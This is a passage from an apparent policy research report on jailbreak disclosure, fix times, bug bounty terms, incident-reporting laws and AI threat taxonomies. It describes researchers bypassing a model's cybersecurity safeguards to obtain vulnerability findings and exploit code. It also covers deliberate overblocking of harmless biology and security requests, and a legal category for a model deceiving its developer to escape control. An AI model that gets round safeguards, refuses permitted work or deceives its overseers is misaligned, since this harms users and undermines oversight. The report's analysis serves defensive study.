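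The evidence favours Barton-Cooper and Gleave on the narrower point. Anthropic's tests show that a developer can block a reported technique in days if it has a filter it can retrain. Google is right about the underlying weakness, which no developer has removed. But slow progress on that weakness is a poor reason to turn away reports, because a temporary filter protects people in the meantime and engineers working on the weakness would need to know which attacks succeed. The reply depends heavily on research connected with one company, and nobody has published comparable fix times for Google's models.

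### The Claude Fable 5 episode

The best-documented fix of 2026 was made while the model was unavailable. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin.

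During launch week, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that Amodei had declined. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

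Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US government had never before extended export controls to AI models themselves and to providing access to them.

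#### Which jailbreak prompted the order

Early reports pointed to two different jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) linked the order to work by the UK AI Security Institute, but noted that the Wall Street Journal named Amazon. On 9 June, Davies had written that the institute's team built a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours of getting access. After two more days, it sometimes worked for multi-step tasks. The team had made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak but had not yet found one.

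Anthropic's own statements support the Amazon account. On 12 June, the company wrote that the order gave no details of the security concern, but that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. By 30 June, it had confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report. The UK finding is a less likely trigger because Anthropic had already disclosed it in the documentation published with the model, as CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes.

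The government's account is less precise but supports the same conclusion. A senior official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around the safeguards (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The order's formal grounds were the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. Amazon confirmed only that governments sometimes ask for its advice on security.

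Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports another reason for keeping the models offline. An official said the government first needed to strengthen the defences of its own national security systems. A new filter on Fable 5 would not have met that condition. The jailbreak report probably set off the order, but the length of the shutdown may also have depended on other things.

#### How serious the jailbreak was

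Anthropic described the reported jailbreak as narrow and minor. The Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same work to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

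Officials thought the problem was much worse. They told Fox Business that the workaround opened the full cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a bypass that produced simple results on some programs might produce more dangerous ones on others. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest model, but neither side has published enough for an outsider to settle the question.

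One outside expert, Luta Security head Katie Moussouris, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it. These judgements are compatible because an easy jailbreak does not necessarily give attackers much.

#### What changed before the models returned

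Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore it for a selected group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government was in effect controlling who could use the model rather than what it would answer, which was not an option for a public product like Fable 5.

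The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that when a request does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99 percent figure covers only the reported technique, not the older jailbreaks that 0DIN had found worked on Fable 5.

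In its account, Anthropic mentions no change to the underlying model. It says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the shutdown is hard to explain by the quality of the original safeguards alone.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share new safeguards for testing. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, wrote that the government had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. In his public announcement, Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Fox Business'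 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* concluded that it was not clear which changes had persuaded officials.

The 19 days are therefore a poor measure of how long the technical fix took. Anthropic hasn't said when the new classifier was ready. If building it took about as long as the 2025 tests suggest, most of the 19 days probably went on reviewing the evidence, testing the safeguards and negotiating. The public was exposed to the jailbreak for only about three days, because the model was withdrawn long before the classifier was deployed. The withdrawal also cut off everyone who had been using the model harmlessly, in a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

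#### The cost in refused requests

The new filter blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. This matters particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Moussouris argued that overcautious safeguards hurt defenders and leave bugs in place for others to find. Anthropic accepted some of this overblocking deliberately, explaining that Fable 5's classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk security requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

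Reducing wrongful refusals took longer than adding the block. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about ordinary health. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, creating new training data and checking that the classifier still caught dangerous requests. Professional research in areas such as virology stayed blocked.

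A developer can block an attack within days by using a broad filter, but the filter will also block some legitimate requests, and making it precise takes much longer. The attack may therefore stop working weeks before ordinary users can get their answers again. Records of fix times normally include only the date the attack stopped working.

### What the dated cases show

Public records with usable dates are scarce. This table includes cases from earlier in this report and two from the Fable 5 episode. A date after "by" is when somebody noticed the change, which may have happened earlier.

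| Case | Reported | Fixed | Made public | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reveals training data | 30 August 2023 | Original inputs fail by 4 January 2024 | 28 November 2023 | At most 127 days |
| Dropbox's variant of that attack | 24 January 2024 | Variant fails by 29 January 2024 | 2024, after the fix | At most 5 days |
| Four companies' models reproduce books | 9 September 2025 | Still works on some systems on 9 December 2025 | 2026 | More than 91 days on those systems |
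| Universal jailbreak of an xAI model | October 2025 | Unknown | August 2026, without the method | Unknown |
| UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 | By 9 June 2026 | Unknown | 9 June 2026, in outline | Unknown |
| Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 12 June 2026, in outline | About 19 days |

The two ChatGPT cases show that the time to a fix depends heavily on what the developer already has in place. The first report presented OpenAI with a new kind of problem. When Dropbox reported its variant, OpenAI already had a filter for the original inputs and may only have had to extend it. In both cases, the date in the table is when particular inputs stopped working, not when memorisation ended.

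The books case is the slowest with a known date, but that may not reflect a failure to act. Developers may disagree about whether reproducing a novel is a security problem, or may be unwilling to accept a filter that blocks harmless quotations. A slow fix can also mean that the repair is hard or that the developer gives it low priority.

The xAI case has no fix date because nobody at the company seems to have answered the report. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that produced dangerous chemical weapons information, and received only an automated reply. xAI may have fixed the problem without saying so, so the lack of an answer is evidence of how it handled the report but doesn't show whether the model is still vulnerable.

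Government testers have found many more flaws than the table includes. UK AISI reports that its 2025 biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, but gives no dates for any fixes. In April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, but that figure does not measure how long OpenAI took to respond.

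These cases are not a fair sample, because they come from researchers who chose to publish or from an incident so large that the company had to explain itself. The bug bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic run for biological and chemical jailbreaks require confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The missing cases could include many fixes made within a day, many reports that led to no fix, or both, so an average of the four known or bounded fix times in the table would be meaningless.

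The table does show that OpenAI and Anthropic have each blocked a reported attack in less than three weeks. Project Zero currently gives software vendors 90 days before it publishes the details of a bug. That looks like more than enough time to block an attack with a filter on a hosted model, at least when the developer treats the report as urgent. These two fixes don't show how quickly flaws in open-weight models can be fixed, and they are weak evidence about flaws that need further training or a new kind of defence.

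Gleave's experience at FAR.AI suggests that the main obstacle to a fix is often how much priority developers give it. Even when an established testing organisation reports a flaw, developers listen but dispute its severity, set their own timetable and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. Without such figures, researchers who report a flaw can't reliably predict how long the fix will take.

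## Where can a model flaw be reported, and on what terms?

A researcher who finds an ordinary security bug in an AI product, such as a way to read another customer's files, can usually report it through a public programme and may be paid. Jailbreaks are harder to report because the largest US developers exclude them from their main bug programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks in biology but require secrecy in return. European and US state laws on AI incidents mostly apply only after something has gone badly wrong.

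### The disclosure policies of 264 companies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the broadest survey of company policies on reporting vulnerabilities. It covers 264 companies from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. Some develop models, while others sell AI apps or tools for building them. The researchers looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and elsewhere on the web.

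Researchers found a reporting channel at 168 companies, or 64 percent of those they examined. Forty percent of the companies ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports, and 16 percent accepted reports under published rules without paying. Another 8 percent gave only a contact, such as an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among model developers, however, 48 percent mentioned them and only 8 percent lacked a channel.

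A policy may mention a flaw only to exclude it. This table shows how many times the policies put some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (confident false answers) | 1 | 6 |

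Companies mostly accept reports of a flaw if it breaks a traditional security rule, whatever method the attacker used. Most of these companies would accept a report that Tansy, the invented library assistant, let a borrower cancel someone else's late fee, but most would reject a report that a borrower talked it into revealing the murderer. The counts are small, and the 27 percent acceptance rate for jailbreaks comes from only 11 policies.

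A company whose policy does not mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, did not mention them in its policy, yet it patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The 18 percent figure therefore measures how many companies tell researchers their position on AI flaws, and more companies than that probably act on reports.

### Policies lag behind papers and incidents

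Piao and colleagues also used archived copies of the policies to see when companies first mentioned AI. The earliest mention was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. By then, public records of AI incidents went back six years, and academics had been asking since 2006 whether machine learning could be secure.

Company policies trailed research most clearly on model extraction. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of this flaw until Google and Microsoft did in 2023, about seven years later.

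The researchers conclude that companies reacted much faster to prompt injection, but their main example is doubtful. It is a note about prompt injection by Asana, which makes work-planning software, and they date it to March 2020 in one passage and June 2020 in another. Willison coined the term only in September 2022, so the note is probably later than either date. The dates of AI mentions in policies are better evidence of a recent rush, since 70 percent are from 2023 and 2024, compared with about 45 percent of the incidents and papers.

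The three groups also focus on different problems. The researchers matched 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Papers at four leading security conferences concentrated on technical attacks, as the companies' policies did. A quarter of those papers covered model extraction or a related attack that recovers training data.

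Some of this mismatch comes from the sources. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, which cover visible harms more than data leaks that companies quietly fixed, and security conferences publish security research. A company may also have accepted reports of AI flaws under general rules for years before those rules mentioned AI. The study therefore measures when companies gave researchers clear instructions, not when they started fixing the flaws.

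### One flaw, several forms

Anyone who finds a transferable flaw has to report it to each affected developer separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They are part of the team that built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool meant to replace those forms with one.

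Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Four of the systems took reports about only one company's products. The team identified five problems:

- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and fewer still knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.
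- **Unclear scope.** Some systems took only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they sorted flaws into incompatible categories.
- **Uneven questions.** The number of fields ran from seven on OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 on the form for ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by the US non-profit MITRE.
- **Little sharing.** The team found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.
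- **Illegal material.** Few systems warned finders that merely possessing evidence of some flaws, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images, can be a crime.

Recipients of flaw reports said they needed to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, because that determines how urgent the repair is, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included this question.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool displays advice on contacting the authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise the finder fills in six required fields and up to about 30 in all. The tool turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, suggests recipients based on the model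 involved, and sends the report to those the finder selects. It keeps no central copy, so there is no store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal from it.

The team released the tool as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Its design covers dozens of recipients, but Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a report to download. No public data shows how many people have used the tool or whether any developer has fixed a flaw because of it.

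Its most useful connection may be to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software bugs. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review each report and, if they think it's warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. Someone also checks whether other products share the weakness. Using VINCE doesn't automatically involve CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CERT/CC announced that CISA would require anyone reporting to it after 17 November 2026 to use a separate new system.

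### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI and Anthropic each run several programmes, and the terms depend on the type of flaw.

| Programme | What it covers | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection against AI agents and other abuse of products, but not jailbreaks | Not stated in the launch announcement | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Confidentiality agreement | Up to $50,000 |
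| Anthropic public bug bounty | Bugs in code and infrastructure, but not jailbreaks | After Anthropic's written confirmation | Varies |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Confidentiality agreement, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards | Allowed once the timing is agreed | None |

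OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March to cover problems that could harm users but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $7,500 for serious flaws that the finder can reproduce consistently. A prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify. That threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some attacks that would be useful to criminals. A criminal who sent ten people an injection that works 40 percent of the time could expect about four victims.

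The CVE list, the main public record of security bugs, also omits jailbreaks of ChatGPT. The list gives each bug a number so that people can refer to it consistently. OpenAI (2025) assigns these numbers to bugs in its own products, but it excludes jailbreaks and generally doesn't number problems on its servers. Users can therefore look up old bugs in software that OpenAI distributes, but not old jailbreaks of its models.

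Anthropic's public bounty has a similar exclusion. In the rules dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic asks people who find a jailbreak to email it instead. Its earlier *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different email address for these reports, which is a small example of why researchers struggle to find the right channel.

In its bounty rules, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation, whereas Project Zero's 90-day deadline runs out whether or not the vendor replies. Researchers may still report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, and the 2025 policy encourages separate reports to each one affected.

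### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Huawei

Google's bug bounty accepts reports of some attacks on its models, but not jailbreaks. According to Longpre and colleagues, it covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines and directs complaints about content elsewhere. Piao and colleagues quote two of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and preventing them fully may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense if the aim is to protect customers from each other, but it doesn't address the risk that a user will get instructions for hurting people who have never used Google's model.

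Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two alternatives built into Google's product, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, and Google did not promise to act on reports sent through either.

Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their bug programmes. Meta has objected that some AI flaws cannot be reproduced consistently. SpaceXAI directs model issues to a safety email address, the same one from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

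Even so, Piao and colleagues count Google and Meta among nine "active supporters" of AI vulnerability reports, along with Microsoft and Anthropic. The label is fair for the flaws these companies accept, for which they publish examples or testing guides, or offer special rewards. But it does not mean that they welcome reports of jailbreaks.

The study places the Chinese company Huawei in the silent group, whose policies do not mention AI vulnerabilities. Several leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, and other companies host copies of them. A finder who tells only the developer does not reach those hosts, and no company policy can solve this problem.

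### Closed programmes for biology, an open one for cybersecurity

The biology programmes are narrow, selective and confidential. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into a permanent private programme and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The GPT-5.5 version offered the full prize to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five test questions without triggering moderation. The agreement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

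Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has similar terms. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to discuss the jailbreaks, test questions, safeguards or models. Anthropic may share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

These terms are awkward for anyone who finds a jailbreak that works on more than one company's models. Anthropic's general policy encourages finders to notify every affected company, but it covers ordinary security bugs. The biology agreement forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without consent, so a participant who wants to warn OpenAI would apparently have to ask Anthropic first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the legal position is ambiguous at both companies.

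Anthropic's cyber programme, opened after the Fable 5 shutdown, has much looser terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The main drawbacks are that the programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of misuse of one model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does. After the US government reacted to a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it could handle the next one openly. The timing supports them, but there is also a safety reason to treat cyber and biological jailbreaks differently. Defenders can patch a software bug that a jailbroken model reveals, but they have no comparable fix for a dangerous biological recipe once it is public. That justifies withholding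 the prompts and answers, but not permanently hiding that somebody found a jailbreak and the company fixed it.

### Scoring the severity of a cyber jailbreak

Companies and governments also lack a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, as the argument over Fable 5 showed. When the model returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

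An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

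The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe bug in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, since no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour would be identical, because every scanner now detects the bug.

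A severity score can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model, so a CJS level needs a date as much as an attack success rate does. The score falls as other tools catch up. It can also rise suddenly if a technique that a trusted finder kept secret becomes public, because its discoverability score goes from zero to the maximum.

The scale leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak would suggest no capability gain and a level of CJS-0, while US officials would have scored it much higher. The two sides can use the scale to identify which question they disagree about, but they still need to agree on what the technique can do. The scale is also a draft by a company with an interest in the results, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical misuse.

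### The case for secrecy and the complaints

The best reason for secrecy, as with any embargo, is to give the company time to fix the flaw. OpenAI asks finders to keep security bugs confidential until it has a fix or has sufficiently reduced the risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this reasoning also applies to powerful jailbreaks, but they object that the confidentiality agreements have no end date. A conventional embargo lasts a few months, whereas a participant in Anthropic's biology programme still needs permission to discuss a jailbreak years after the company has blocked it.

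Piao and colleagues collected companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws, such as jailbreaks, from ordinary bounties. Eight said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that the results were hard to reproduce, and two that they could not patch the flaws. OpenAI, for instance, argued that model safety issues are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

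Some of these reasons are sound. A bounty that paid for every rude answer would attract more trivial reports than its staff could handle. But OpenAI and Anthropic have shown with their biology programmes that a company can pay only for the few jailbreaks that meet a strict standard.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that developers grade the severity of accepted reports themselves, often against criteria outsiders can't see, and have a reason to grade low because a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. They add that developers may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence.

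The first complaint fits Gleave's experience of developers disputing severity. The second is more speculative. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, and later backed away from that position. This shows that the company worries about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that anyone left a report unanswered because of them. Understaffing could also leave reports unanswered, and an outsider couldn't tell which was the cause.

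They also exaggerate slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to take a jailbreak that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic invites such reports by email without a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI has offered a feedback form for model issues. Neither route comes with a clear promise that a person will read the report, decide how serious it is and tell the finder what happened.

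Poor terms can make flaws harder to keep secret. Some researchers publish jailbreaks on social media instead of signing a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic has warned that a malicious finder may sell a flaw to criminals if legitimate channels don't pay well. In online discussion of the GPT-5.5 bounty, one potential participant wrote that the subject was a good match but a confidentiality agreement was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled testers stay away.

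Developers can also warn each other. Under an agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share information about jailbreaks and defences. This could alert several companies to a transferable flaw without the finder having to contact each one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. A finder who tells one member still cannot count on the others hearing about the flaw, and companies outside the group may not hear at all.

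### What the law requires developers to report

Several laws require developers to report AI incidents or software vulnerabilities to the authorities. Their deadlines are much shorter than a 90-day disclosure window, but they start from different events.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does it cover a jailbreak that has harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to health or property | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
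| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that a malicious actor has exploited | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available | Not if only a researcher has used it |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
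| New York's RAISE Act | A similar kind of incident | 72 hours | Probably not |

The AI Act includes two reporting duties. One applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, and the EU has postponed its rules for those until December 2027 at the earliest. The other already applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act requires these developers to report "without undue delay", and a voluntary EU code sets specific deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

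The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, comes closest to covering flaws before they do damage, because an attack counts even if the attacker gained little. It applies to products with digital elements, including software that customers install, and covers online services mainly when they are part of such a product. A criminal's prompt injection against an AI programming tool would probably have to be reported. A user's jailbreak on their own account fits the duty poorly, because the duty is aimed at attacks made without the system owner's permission. The act also lets anyone voluntarily report a vulnerability to the national cybersecurity teams, but the teams don't have to treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

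Under California's law, most categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to report that even if nobody was hurt, but the category covers the model's own conduct, not a user tricking the model. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

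A company that learns of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could therefore usually keep it from the authorities without breaking any of these laws, provided nobody had used it to cause harm. Anthropic's promise to tell US officials about significant jailbreaks goes further than these laws require. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to coordinate between organisations, not to file the reports regulators require, so it doesn't fill the gap.

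### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually means breaking the developer's terms of use, because the tester has to ask for forbidden help. The developer could close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* lists the lack of legal protection for outside testers as one of three main obstacles to fixing AI flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) likewise recommends that developers protect responsible researchers.

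The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its testing rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18 percent of those that did not. Those figures do not show whether the promise covers jailbreaks, which many of the same policies exclude.

Anthropic's 2025 policy leaves unclear whether its safe harbour covers adversarial testing of models. The safe harbour protects good-faith research into vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", but the policy puts such testing out of scope while inviting people to email jailbreaks. A tester could reasonably read the invitation as permission, yet Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. A 2024 version of OpenAI's bug bounty rules was clearer. It expressly extended safe harbour to research on model issues, even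 though the bounty did not accept reports of them.

A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. It cannot prevent legal action by a prosecutor or by another company whose service was involved in the testing. A tester who tries the same jailbreak on five developers' models needs five safe harbours, each with its own conditions. No company can make it lawful to keep child sexual abuse material as evidence of a flaw.

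## Do published threat taxonomies mislead practitioners and policymakers?

Threat taxonomies can mislead people, but their scope is a bigger problem than their age. Of six events recorded in 2025 and 2026, the latest editions of the NIST and MITRE taxonomies clearly cover only two. Both taxonomies describe attacks on AI systems, but in the other four events the AI was either the attacker's tool or went wrong without an attacker. The attacks listed in the EU AI Act match none of the six by name. Even so, nobody seems to have documented a loss caused by relying on an out-of-date taxonomy.

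### How people build and use a taxonomy

Researchers usually build a threat taxonomy by collecting papers, grouping similar attacks and naming each group. For *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, for example, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) gathered 272 papers. They used GPT-4.1 to help with an initial sort by type of study and by how much access the attacker had. They then reviewed the papers themselves, assigned labels and revised the classes several times. They last updated the collection in May 2026.

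Classifying attacks requires judgement. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of jailbreak research, puts each attack under its main mechanism, while Hong and colleagues give an attack every label that applies. An attack that combines two methods therefore appears under one heading in *SoK* and two in Hong and colleagues' taxonomy.

A taxonomy's contents are older than its publication date. *SoK*, published in May 2026, lists 34 attacks: nine from 2023, 17 from 2024, eight from 2025 and none from 2026. An attack can also be older than its listed date. *SoK* dates the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks to 2024, but people were already sharing them in 2023.

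Other taxonomies start from incidents. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developed its classification of harms partly by labelling about 100 incidents. The AIAAIC repository tested its classification on 39 incident reports. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes AIAAIC as a collection of more than 2,200 incidents covered by the media, with nine main types of harm and 69 subtypes. Taxonomies like these can include failures that involve no attacker, but they overrepresent harms that make the news.

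Security staff use taxonomies to decide what to test, and regulators use them to decide what to require. NIST wrote its guide for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and wants it to inform other standards. Following the guide is voluntary, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding on the systems it covers.

### Four taxonomies and their revisions

| Taxonomy | Editions compared | Main additions |
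|---|---|---|
| NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* | January 2024 and March 2025 | Agents, benchmarks, an index and more on supply chains |
| MITRE ATLAS | June 2021 and November 2025 | A net 54 techniques and 39 sub-techniques |
| OWASP's lists | August 2023 and November 2024, plus a list for agents in December 2025 | Leaked system instructions, weaknesses in search databases and risks specific to agents |
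| Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act | April 2021 draft and 2024 law | Model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |

Digital Policy Alert dates the two editions of NIST's guide to 4 January 2024 and 24 March 2025. The first already covered language models and prompt injection, and Willison complained about how it classified jailbreaks. Vassilev, who co-wrote the guide, lists agents, supply-chain attacks and benchmark datasets among the updates in the second. The second edition's index lists 13 kinds of attack on predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and 13 on generative AI, with five kinds appearing in both.

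NIST drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research. Vassilev cites a search that found more than 11,354 papers posted between 2021 and July 2024, eight months before the new edition came out. That edition has 30 pages on predictive AI, the older subject, and 21 on generative AI, including less than one page on agents. In June 2025, NIST noted an error on the first page of the index and left the correction for a future revision.

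ATLAS has changed much more. It started in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021). Fourteen of its 16 tactics, the attacker's broad goals, came from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. By September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. Two months later, *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, listed 84 and 56. ATLAS gained 65 techniques and sub-techniques in its first 51 months and 28 in the next two.

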